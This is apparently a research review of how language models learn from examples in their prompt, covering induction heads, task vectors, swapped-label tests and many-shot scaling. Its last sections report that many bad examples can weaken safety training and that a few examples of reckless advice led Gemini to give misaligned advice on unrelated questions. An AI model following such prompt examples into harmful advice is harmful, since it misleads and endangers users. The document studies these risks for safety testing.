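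It could do this with either of two mechanisms. A statistical induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them, which works for any chain. A "task recognition head" instead identifies the chain and recalls its probabilities from the weights:

task vector = average of λ(previous state, state) over the sequence

prediction = ψ(current state, task vector)

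The first layer computes λ, second-layer attention takes the average, and the second-layer MLP computes ψ. When Gibson and colleagues moved the task vector from one chain's sequence into another's, the network made predictions for the first chain. Each mechanism also has a cruder form that uses only the frequencies of single states, which gives four phases in all.

| Number of training chains | What the network learns |
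|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Recognises stored chains and fails on new ones |
| About 94 to 7,000 | First handles any chain, then shifts to stored chains after long training |
| Above about 7,000 | Keeps the mechanism that handles any chain |

The lower threshold seems to depend on which circuit forms first. Slowing the growth of the induction circuit roughly doubled this threshold, and giving the network the identity of the current chain raised it tenfold. The upper threshold, which is an extrapolation, seems to depend on capacity. In a simplified version of the network, removing one layer from the part that computes ψ lowered the upper threshold by a factor of ten. Extra capacity can thus favour stored solutions when the data are not diverse enough, as Li and Webb proposed for their larger network.

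These results complicate the idea that diversity promotes abstract mechanisms, because task vectors formed when there were few tasks, while diverse data produced a form of induction head. Diversity seems to favour mechanisms that work without a stored list of cases. These include induction heads, but the task recognition head can also learn to handle new chains if the data are diverse and its vector can hold all 100 transition probabilities.

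Long training also had opposite effects in the two studies, making Li and Webb's networks more abstract and Gibson and colleagues' networks with an intermediate number of chains less abstract. A likely reason is that memorising the exact chains gives better predictions than estimating a chain from a short sequence, so training favours it. On the ABA task, a network that has learned the rule gains nothing by going back to a less abstract solution.

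*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a similar sequence theoretically for documents generated from a mixture of topics. Above a threshold of diversity, the general solution comes first and lasts longer as diversity increases, but eventually gives way to a specialised one. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), also a theoretical study, finds that diverse training can speed up learning, because a network that has learned what the tasks share then learns their differences much faster.

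Task vectors also form in networks trained on numerical functions. In a small transformer that Han et al. trained on several families of linear functions, separate representations of the families emerged at the same time as matching ways of computing the answer. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) injected hidden states from a three-layer network into prompts without examples. The mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for guessing, but still higher than with the examples in the prompt.

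These task vectors formed only with some prompt formats. An arrow between input and output, as in Hendel and colleagues' prompts, prevented them from forming. The vectors were also less distinct in deeper networks, apparently because the task information spread over more layers. Adding a training objective that rewarded correct answers when the vector was injected made the vector nearly as effective as the examples. Ordinary training can therefore produce a network that learns well from its prompt without encoding the task in one strong vector.

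## How much of the improvement with model size these mechanisms explain

Even some very small networks form abstract heads, so the presence of these heads can't explain all of the advantage larger models have. Larger models could still benefit from having stronger abstract heads, but whether they do depends partly on which measure of in-context learning improves with size.

### What improves with size

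The difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens does not improve with model size. Olsson and colleagues checked whether this came from their choice of tokens. When they compared the last token of an 8,192-token context with various earlier ones, the difference still varied only slightly between models, and for some choices the small models did slightly better. They suggest that larger models know more about the world and therefore need less information from the context.

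Few-shot accuracy improves with model size, as Brown and colleagues found with GPT-3. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, states that in-context learning emerges only above a certain model size, which was originally around 100 billion parameters and keeps shrinking. But few-shot accuracy combines several abilities. A larger model may label film reviews better because it understands them better, recognises the task more reliably, or learns from the examples which label goes with which kind of review. To isolate this last ability, researchers use examples that contradict what the model already knows.

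### Labels that contradict their meaning

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, swapped the labels in the examples, so that good reviews were labeled "negative" and bad ones "positive", but scored the answers against the true labels. A model that is normally 90% accurate would stay at 90% if it ignored the swap and fall to 10% if it followed the swap perfectly.

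When the prompt gave 16 examples per label and all the labels were flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, measured against the correct labels, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Accuracy for Google's PaLM models fell to as low as 31%, while small models rarely fell below 50%. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges with size.

These models differed in more than size, though. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion parameters but fell only to about 50%. Wei and colleagues counted it as "small" because it behaved like the small models, which makes the argument partly circular. PaLM provides better evidence, because its three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) had the same training data. But Flan-PaLM, a version further trained on instructions, did not fall clearly below 50% at any size.

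Replacing the labels with "foo" and "bar" also hurt small models more than large ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it at 540 billion.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the swapped-label test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that models of this size cannot override what a label means. The main evidence is an "override rate" of exactly zero, but this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one. These labels always differ, so the rate would be zero for any model.

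The accuracies are more informative. The table shows results on SST-2, a set of film reviews, with eight examples in the prompt. The last column gives each model's fall in accuracy divided by the fall that a perfect reversal would cause.

| Model | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Share of a full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 84.2% | 66.9% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 81.6% | 11% |
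| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1% | 63.0% | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 55.8% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 52.1% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 47.4% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9% | 37.4% | 65% |

The base Llama model, which is less than a twentieth the size of the largest GPT-3 model, followed the swapped labels more often than their usual meaning. Its instruction-tuned version followed them less, in line with the results for Flan-PaLM. Size made no consistent difference within the Gemma family, where the middle-sized model followed the swapped labels least. The three Gemma models ranked in the same order on IMDB, another set of reviews.

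These models also saw only eight examples, compared with 32 for a two-label task in the 2023 study. The base Llama model's accuracy fell from 66.4% with four swapped examples to 37.4% with eight, so more examples might have produced a fuller reversal.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it tested, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, could learn swapped labels on text-classification tasks. Overriding prior knowledge therefore doesn't require hundreds of billions of parameters, although size may still make it easier.

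### The same kinds of head at four sizes

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) looked for the heads behind this behaviour in Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained 12 labelled sentences and a new one to label, with simple classes such as animals versus food or English versus Spanish.

Gao and Gao had already worked out the mechanism in models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. At each label token, heads in the middle layers store the class of the preceding sentence. At the end of the prompt, "reader" heads attend to labels whose stored class matches that of the new sentence and copy them. "Brake" heads suppress labels, mainly the most recent one. Gao and Gao describe the readers as induction heads that match by class instead of by token, much like the heads for months and animals that Olsson and colleagues observed in 2022.

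They measured performance by the margin, the log-probability of the label that the examples call for minus that of the other label. Testing each prompt with natural and swapped labels let them separate two influences:

R = (natural margin + swapped margin) / 2

P = (natural margin − swapped margin) / 2

R is the part of the margin that follows the examples, and P is the part that follows the meaning of the label words. The margin with swapped labels is R − P, so it is positive only if the examples have a larger effect than the words' meaning. All values in the table are in nats. For the last two rows, Gao and Gao removed heads one at a time and added up the significant effects.

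| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped-label margin | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| R (examples) | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| P (word meaning) | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Margin supplied by readers | 2.08 | 2.60 | 4.69 | 5.94 |
| Word meaning held back by brakes | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.61 | 4.03 |

All four models, including the one with 0.6 billion parameters, have both readers and brakes. In that smallest model, the effects of the examples and of its prior knowledge are almost equally strong and cancel out. In the larger models, the readers contribute more and the brakes suppress more of the words' meaning.

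The larger models must give more weight to the examples relative to the words' meaning, because a better understanding of the sentences by itself can't explain this result. Knowing more clearly that a sentence is about animals should strengthen both R and P. If both had grown by the same factor, the swapped-label margin would have stayed near zero, but R grew 3.6-fold and P 2.6-fold.

The evidence that the heads cause this change is weaker. It comes from four models in one family, and Gao and Gao screened 640 heads in each of the two larger models but only 288 in each of the smaller ones. They did show that the readers' strength matters in the 4-billion-parameter model, where doubling the output of three readers raised the margin by 0.40 nats with rare words as labels, compared with 0.04 for three random heads. But amplifying those three could not replace the other 17 readers that Gao and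 Gao had identified. A more direct test would strengthen the readers and brakes in the smallest model and check whether it then follows swapped labels.

Model size alone doesn't determine whether readers form. Gao and Gao found that the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model never developed readers during training and never learned the task, although the smaller Qwen3 model did both.

### Recognising a task and learning a new one

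Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, divide in-context learning into two abilities. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the examples and applying what the model already knows about it. Task learning means picking up a new mapping from inputs to labels. If a model uses only task recognition, it doesn't matter which label accompanies which input:

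P(y | x, pairs) = P(y | x, inputs, labels)

Here x is the query and y is the answer. The right-hand side contains the example inputs and the labels, but not which label goes with which input. A list of film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" is enough to suggest sentiment analysis, even if every review has the wrong label.

Pan and colleagues tested models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification datasets with three kinds of prompt. Prompts with correct labels allow both recognition and learning. Prompts with random labels make only recognition useful. Prompts with arbitrary labels, such as numbers, and no task description require learning.

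Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew. With eight examples, even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by around 10 percentage points, and the smallest OPT model by around 5. Accuracy with arbitrary labels rose with size, and larger models also benefited more from extra examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model did about as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ones. The trend was weaker on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

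These results suggest that task learning accounts for much of the improvement with size, but random labels may hide some improvement in recognition. A large model might recognise the task better than a small one but lose this advantage because it also learns from the wrong pairs. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) provides some theoretical support for this. In its analysis, small models rely mainly on the most important features of the input, while larger ones cover more features and are more easily affected by noise.

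The two abilities are also hard to separate. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might handle arbitrary labels by connecting them to concepts it learned in training, which would be an advanced form of recognition. For example, a model that works out that "1" means a good review still relies on its existing knowledge of reviews.

The two abilities may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning. Two small models, combined adaptively, outperformed one with more than twice the parameters. Larger models may therefore do better partly because they balance the two abilities better.

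Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, looked for recognition inside eight transformers with 774 million to 13 billion parameters. Kim gave each model a prompt that paired people with sports and replaced the output of a late MLP with its output from another prompt. The replacement preserved 89% to 149% of the examples' effect when the other prompt also concerned sports, but almost none when it concerned a different category, such as food.

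The signal did not grow steadily with model size. It preserved 122% of the effect in the smallest transformer and 125% in the largest. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' flat curve, but the measure is relative to each model's own few-shot effect, so it would not show growth in the signal that matched growth in that effect. The measure also counts any word from the right category, so the late MLP may just promote names of sports instead of representing the task.

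### Heads for recognition and heads for learning

In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue identified separate attention heads for the two abilities. They studied six Llama, Qwen and Yi models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, on seven classification datasets with eight examples per prompt.

Their method uses the vectors that convert a hidden state into logits for the label words. These vectors span a small subspace. A head's recognition score is the length of its output's projection onto that subspace, so it is high if the head strongly affects the labels in general. The learning score measures how far the head favours the right label over the others:

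learning score = average of [output · (vector of right label − vector of wrong label)] / recognition score

For example, suppose the right answer is "positive", with vector (1, 0, 0), and the wrong answer is "negative", with vector (0, 1, 0). A head that writes (3, 2.8, 0.1) has a recognition score of 4.1 but a learning score of only 0.2 / 4.1 = 0.05, because it promotes both labels almost equally. A head that writes (0.5, −0.5, 1) has a recognition score of 0.71 and a learning score of 1 / 0.71 = 1.4.

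Yang, Cho and Inoue then removed the top 3% of heads of each kind from Llama-3-8B. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were one of the task's labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed too. Without the learning heads, this share fell by only about 10% but accuracy fell by about 30%, so the model still usually answered with one of the task's labels but chose the wrong one more often. The other models showed similar patterns.

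Removing induction heads had much the same effect as removing recognition heads. On average, the top 10% of induction heads ranked around the top 20% for recognition but only around the top 50% for learning. However, Yang, Cho and Inoue scored heads by their attention from the end of the prompt to the example labels, rather than by the standard induction score. FV heads also attend to those labels, so some of the heads counted as induction heads may be FV heads.

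They also built task vectors from the outputs of each group of heads and added them to prompts without examples. Vectors from recognition heads raised accuracy on the classification tasks to roughly the few-shot level, while vectors from learning heads helped less. This makes sense for sentiment analysis, where the model can already tell a good review from a bad one and mainly needs to know which words to answer with. When the task was to write a positive or negative review, vectors from learning heads worked better.

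"Recognition" has a narrower meaning in this study than in Pan and colleagues' study. A model that always picks "positive" or "negative" at random would have perfect recognition by this measure, but Pan and colleagues would find no recognition, because its accuracy would be no better than chance. This study also did not examine how the strength of either group changes with model size, so it can't show which group produces the gains.

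### Whether abstract heads account for the gains

Two findings suggest that abstract heads help larger models learn better from their prompts. Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy depends more on FV heads as models grow. The models with clear symbol abstraction heads also complete ABA and ABB patterns almost perfectly, while the GPT-2 models, which have weak ones or none, do poorly.

Both trends are correlations, and FV scores do not rise with size. Larger models may also be better at carrying out a task once they have identified it. For instance, a larger model may know more capitals, which would raise its accuracy on a country-to-capital prompt even if it were no better at identifying the task. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) discusses evidence that wider networks are more likely to have the features needed to learn rare tasks in training. Examples in a prompt could then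 trigger skills that a smaller model never learned.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how hard it is to distinguish these explanations:

accuracy = chance of identifying the task × chance of carrying it out once identified

Suppose that removing the FV heads halves a model's chance of identifying the task.

| Model | Identifies | Carries out | Accuracy | Accuracy without FV heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
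| Small | 0.6 | 0.6 | 36% | 18% |
| Large, better at identifying | 0.9 | 0.6 | 54% | 27% |
| Large, better at carrying out | 0.6 | 0.9 | 54% | 27% |

Both large models score 18 percentage points higher than the small one. Removing the FV heads lowers the score by 27 points in each large model and by 18 points in the small one. The effect of removing FV heads can therefore grow with model size even if the heads do not improve, so showing that a model needs these heads for an ability does not show that they caused the ability to improve.

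This argument doesn't explain why removing induction heads had no more effect than removing random ones in Yin and Steinhardt's larger models. That result suggests that the balance between the two mechanisms changes with size, but it doesn't show whether FV heads identify tasks better in larger models.

### Exchanging task vectors between models

The two explanations make different predictions about what happens if researchers exchange task vectors between a small and a large model. The models should come from one family with the same training data, such as Pythia. Because their hidden states have different lengths, the researchers would need to fit a linear map between them in each direction on one set of tasks and test it on others. They should take each vector from a prompt with a dummy query, as Hendel and colleagues did, so that it can't contain the answer.

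If the vector brings with it the original model's chance of identifying the task, the numbers in the example give these predictions:

| Test | If the large model identifies better | If the large model carries out better |
|---|---|---|
| Small model with the large model's vector | 54% | 36% |
| Large model with the small model's vector | 36% | 54% |

A failed transfer could also mean that the map had damaged the vector. As a control, the researchers could map a model's own vector to the other model's space and back, then check whether it still works. Real results would probably fall between the two columns, which would give an estimate of how much each ability contributes.

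Existing function-vector experiments don't answer the question because they usually return a vector to the model it came from. The closest result is Kwon and colleagues' successful transfer from Qwen-2.5-72B to Qwen-2.5-7B. It favours the explanation that larger models are better at identifying the task, as does Han et al.'s finding that models perform better on tasks that their hidden states encode more distinctly. But Kwon and colleagues' transfer acted on the last layer, where it could pass on the larger model's answers. Moving a vector between middle layers would be a better test because the smaller model would have to carry out the task itself.

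## Prompts with hundreds of examples and their risks

Most experiments so far put fewer than a hundred examples in the prompt. Early models had little room for more. GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at once, while GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 can process up to 128,000, according to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025). Researchers can now put hundreds or even thousands of examples in a prompt, which they call many-shot prompting.

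Agarwal and colleagues began the systematic study of prompts with hundreds of examples in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024). According to *AdapShot* (2026), they found that these prompts brought substantial improvements, and they tried two methods that need less human-labelled data. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024), Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues found that performance kept rising with thousands of examples on many datasets with a large number of labels.

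### When more examples help

The benefit of adding examples depends strongly on the task. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, reports that accuracy with two classes largely levelled off after 16 to 32 examples. With more classes, accuracy was still rising at 128 examples.

Part of the reason may be that longer prompts cover more categories. BANKING77, a common benchmark, sorts customers' questions to a bank into 77 categories. If a researcher draws n examples at random and all categories are equally common, the chance that a given category appears in the prompt is 1 − (76/77)ⁿ. This is 19% with 16 examples and 81% with 128. With two categories, 16 examples almost certainly include both.

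*On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) separates tasks where a model needs only the most similar examples from tasks where it must understand all of them. The best models did well on the first kind with prompts of up to 64,000 tokens, but many models got much worse on the second kind at only 16,000.

Worked solutions to reasoning problems are even less reliable as examples. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 128 of them. Models trained to reason at length before answering mostly improved, but other models' performance was unstable, and even Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters could get worse. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) found no overall gain for GPT-4.1 on maths and science benchmarks, perhaps because the model already knew the material. GPT-4.1 also made more formatting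 errors with long prompts. The table combines results from the two studies.

| Task | Model | Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number theory | Qwen3-14B (reasoning model) | 16 → 128 | 86.3% → 91.2% |
| Number theory | Qwen3-8B (reasoning model) | 16 → 128 | 83.5% → 86.9% |
| Geometry | Qwen2.5-14B | 16 → 90 | 58.4% → 57.4% |
| MATH500 | GPT-4.1 | 8 → 400 | 86.3% → 82.3% |
| GSM8K | GPT-4.1 | 8 → 400 | 94.5% → 95.1% |
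| GPQA | GPT-4.1 | 8 → 250 | 57.1% → 56.7% |

Both size and training affect how well a model uses a long prompt. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy rose and then fell as examples were added, dropping sharply beyond 900, and that a 14-billion-parameter model handled the added examples better than a 7-billion one. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), going from 8 to 512 examples improved o3-mini by only about 1.8% and GPT-5-mini by 4.7%, but a model with extra training on many-shot prompts gained over 15%.

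*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent comparison of model sizes, using models that also process images. The models saw altered pictures, such as a peacock with three legs, and had to say how many legs were visible. They often answered "2", as for a normal bird. Sixteen examples raised accuracy on altered pictures by 27.2 percentage points in the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and by 15.1 points in the 32-billion-parameter version, while accuracy on normal pictures hardly changed. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions gained less, and their gains were less specific to the altered pictures. On one task, judging which way an object faces, the 8-billion-parameter version got 11.5 points worse on altered pictures.

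This resembles the experiments with swapped labels, where larger models were often better at following examples that contradicted what they had already learned. But the larger models may also have better visual ability, and Wang and colleagues found that examples helped less when that ability was weak.

### The power law

Researchers often describe the effect of extra examples with a power law:

L(n) = C · n^(−α) + K

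L(n) is the loss on an answer that follows n examples. K is the loss that would remain no matter how many examples the prompt contained, C is the amount by which the loss exceeds K with one example, and α determines how fast that excess shrinks as n grows.

Each doubling of n multiplies the part of the loss above K by 2^(−α). If α is 0.2, each doubling leaves 87% of that part, and the six doublings from 4 to 256 examples leave 44%. If α is 0.4, the figures are 76% and 19%. With C = 1, K = 0.5 and α = 0.2, the loss falls from 1.26 nats at 4 examples to 0.83 at 256. Adding 4 examples to the first 4 lowers the loss by about 0.10 nats, while adding 128 to the first 128 lowers it by only 0.05.

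The exponent depends on the task. In small-scale experiments that did not use language models, *Scaling Laws and In-Context Learning* (2025) measured exponents of 0.98 for linear regression, 0.51 for sparse linear regression and 0.43 for decision trees.

Few researchers have measured how α and C change with the size of a language model. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted the power law to seven models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, but mainly to compare it with other curves. One of these, a Bayesian curve, is based on the assumption that the model starts with a probability for each possible task and updates it by Bayes' theorem after every example. In small networks trained on artificial data, the Bayesian curve best predicted the rest of a learning curve from its first 5%. For the seven language models, most differences between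 the curves were not statistically significant, so a good fit is little evidence of how a model learns from examples.

Further evidence suggests that larger models need fewer examples. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave models examples of how a person with a certain personality would answer questions. Llama-3.1-70B began to answer the same way after only a few examples, while models with 7 to 9 billion parameters often needed more.

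A smaller C can also produce such a difference, without a larger α. Suppose a large model has half the C of a small one but the same α and K. To reach the same loss, the small model needs 2^(1/α) times as many examples, which is 32 times as many if α is 0.2. Separating the two explanations requires fitting the whole curve for several sizes of one model family.

### Combining examples with added vectors

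Bigelow and colleagues also steered the models with added vectors, and proposed one formula for the effects of examples and vectors together:

log-odds of the new behaviour = a·m + b + γ · N^(1−α)

Here m is the strength of the added vector, N is the number of examples, and b is the log-odds with no added vector and no examples. The constants a and γ set how strongly the model responds to the vector and the examples, respectively. The exponent follows from the power law, because if the evidence from the nth example shrinks as n^(−α), the total from N examples grows roughly as N^(1−α).

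For instance, let b = −4, a = 1, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without a vector, the probability of the new behaviour is 12% with 4 examples, 50% with 16 and 98% with 64. Adding a vector of strength 1 moves the 50% point from 16 examples to 9. A weak vector can therefore change the probability substantially near the 50% point but hardly at all far from it.

In Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 128 examples, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The correlation was also 0.98 in the 70-billion-parameter model. On a task with swapped sentiment labels, where the model needed far more examples, the correlation was 0.96.

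These correlations are impressive, but Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula's four constants separately for each model and task, using averages over 100 prompts. They tested its predictions on other steering strengths, not on longer prompts. Very strong vectors broke the pattern, pushing the probability towards 50%. The formula describes behaviour but doesn't identify the heads that produce it. The added vectors came from differences between average hidden states, so they were not function vectors.

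### Whether known mechanisms explain the curve

Nobody appears to have tested whether function vectors, task vectors or induction heads keep getting stronger as prompts grow to hundreds of examples. Existing measurements use shorter prompts, and their results are mixed.

Wang and colleagues showed that a function vector is roughly a weighted sum of vectors from single examples. They used up to 10 examples, with a small check at 20. They suggest that further examples are partly redundant once the vector points clearly towards the task. This would explain why accuracy levels off, but they did not test the explanation.

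A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each example contributes a task vector of length 1 plus unrelated noise of length 1, and the heads average these contributions. The cosine similarity between the average and the true task vector is then about 1/√(1 + 1/n). It is 0.71 with one example, 0.94 with 8, 0.98 with 32 and 0.998 with 256, so examples beyond the first few dozen add little.

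This fits two-class tasks, but not tasks that still improve with thousands of examples. For those, a more natural explanation is that heads find a similar example and copy its label, since a longer prompt is more likely to contain a close match. In support of this, Bertsch and colleagues found that the gains did not come from processing many examples together, and Chung and colleagues found that choosing examples similar to the query helped on BANKING77. But on reasoning tasks, similar examples did worse than dissimilar ones, apparently because problems that look alike can require different methods. Simple matching can't explain the gains on those tasks.

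The evidence on task vectors is also indirect:

- Dong and colleagues added a task vector to prompts that already contained examples. On factual tasks, it raised accuracy by 57 percentage points with no examples, 15 with one and 10 with two, so the vector and the examples seem to supply much of the same information.
- *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation* (2025) extracted task vectors from prompts with 10 to 100 examples. The clusters for three tasks, such as comparing numbers or testing divisibility, were distinct up to about 30 examples and then gradually merged, more slowly in Pythia-2.8B than in Llama 3. But this result comes from two-dimensional plots that can distort distances, and merged clusters don't show that the vectors stopped working.

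Bigelow and colleagues found a similar pattern in their steering vectors, whose length jumped after the first example and then grew slowly. When they scaled the vectors to equal length, those from longer prompts had a weaker effect than those from a single question.

A direct test would extract function vectors from prompts with 4, 16, 64 and 256 examples and inject each vector into prompts without examples. It would also remove FV heads and induction heads separately at each length, as Yin and Steinhardt did with ten examples. If the vectors stopped improving at 16 examples while the model's accuracy kept rising, and removing induction heads lowered accuracy more in longer prompts, copying would be the better explanation for the gains beyond 16 examples.

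### Narrow examples with broad effects

Many bad examples in a prompt can weaken the effect of a model's safety training, and larger models tend to need fewer of them. Less obviously, a few bad examples on one subject can change a model's answers on others.

Researchers first saw emergent misalignment after further training, when a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also began to behave badly on unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin et al., 2025) reported the same effect from examples in a prompt and explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context.

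In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports, then asked it 35 questions unrelated to either subject. Another model judged 28.6% of the answers misaligned after the financial examples and 31.4% after the sports examples. When the same advice appeared only as quoted documents, the rates were below 2%. In one case, Gemini told someone who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off all contact with friends and family at home. Human raters who did not know which prompt had produced each answer confirmed the effect.

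Most other models showed little or no effect. The table gives the share of coherent answers that were misaligned after financial examples.

| Model | Examples | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 40.6% |
| Grok 4.1 | 8 | 11.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8 | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.5 | 8 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B and 32B | 8 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8, 64 or 128 | 0% |

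The figure for Gemini comes from a test of only 16 questions, some of them closer to the subject of the examples. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the effect did not grow with model size. Many of the open models refused or became incoherent instead of imitating the examples.

More examples did not make the problem worse in Gemini either. The rate fell from about 40% with two to eight financial examples to 27% with 16 and 8% with 64, as the model refused more often. Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this test, so the decline could also come from the particular examples they added. Still, the result suggests that a harmful effect may not rise with the number of examples as accuracy on an ordinary task does.

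The cause inside the model is unknown. A function vector that encoded "give reckless advice" without reference to money would carry over to other subjects in this way, but nobody appears to have looked for one. A steering experiment by Liu and colleagues gave a negative result.

### What safety tests on small models can miss

A small model can pass a safety test because it learns little from the examples in its prompt. Wang and colleagues found that shuffling the labels made little difference to their small image models, which suggests that these models barely used the content of the examples. Such a model might also ignore bad examples. Testers can check this by giving it harmless examples of an unusual behaviour. If it doesn't pick up that behaviour, its good answers after bad examples are weak evidence of safety.

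The number of examples also affects how well tests on a small model predict a larger model's behaviour. Suppose the values in the worked example of Bigelow and colleagues' formula describe a small model, and a larger model differs only in having γ = 2. With 8 examples, the small model shows the new behaviour 24% of the time and the larger one 84%, so testing the small model at this length would badly underestimate the effect in the larger one. Adding examples can help, but Gemini's results show that testing only long prompts might miss an effect that is strongest in short ones.

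Extrapolating from several small models is safer, but different kinds of context can have opposite trends. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) studied how strongly text in the prompt pulls a model's predictions towards it, using seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models were pulled less by false statements but more by random text. A test that used only false statements would suggest that larger models are always harder to mislead.

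The amount of safety training that works in a small model may not be enough in a large one. Arora and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from five artificial sources, then trained them further to favour one source. The larger networks needed more of this training before they stopped assigning the other sources much probability. These networks had at most 114 million parameters, so the result may not hold for real safety training.

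Differences other than size also matter. Qwen2.5 72B showed no broad misalignment after the financial examples that strongly affected Gemini, so even a large model can be a poor substitute for the one people will use. Tests on small models can find risks with less compute, but developers need to repeat them on the final model, with both short and long prompts, before they can rule a risk out.
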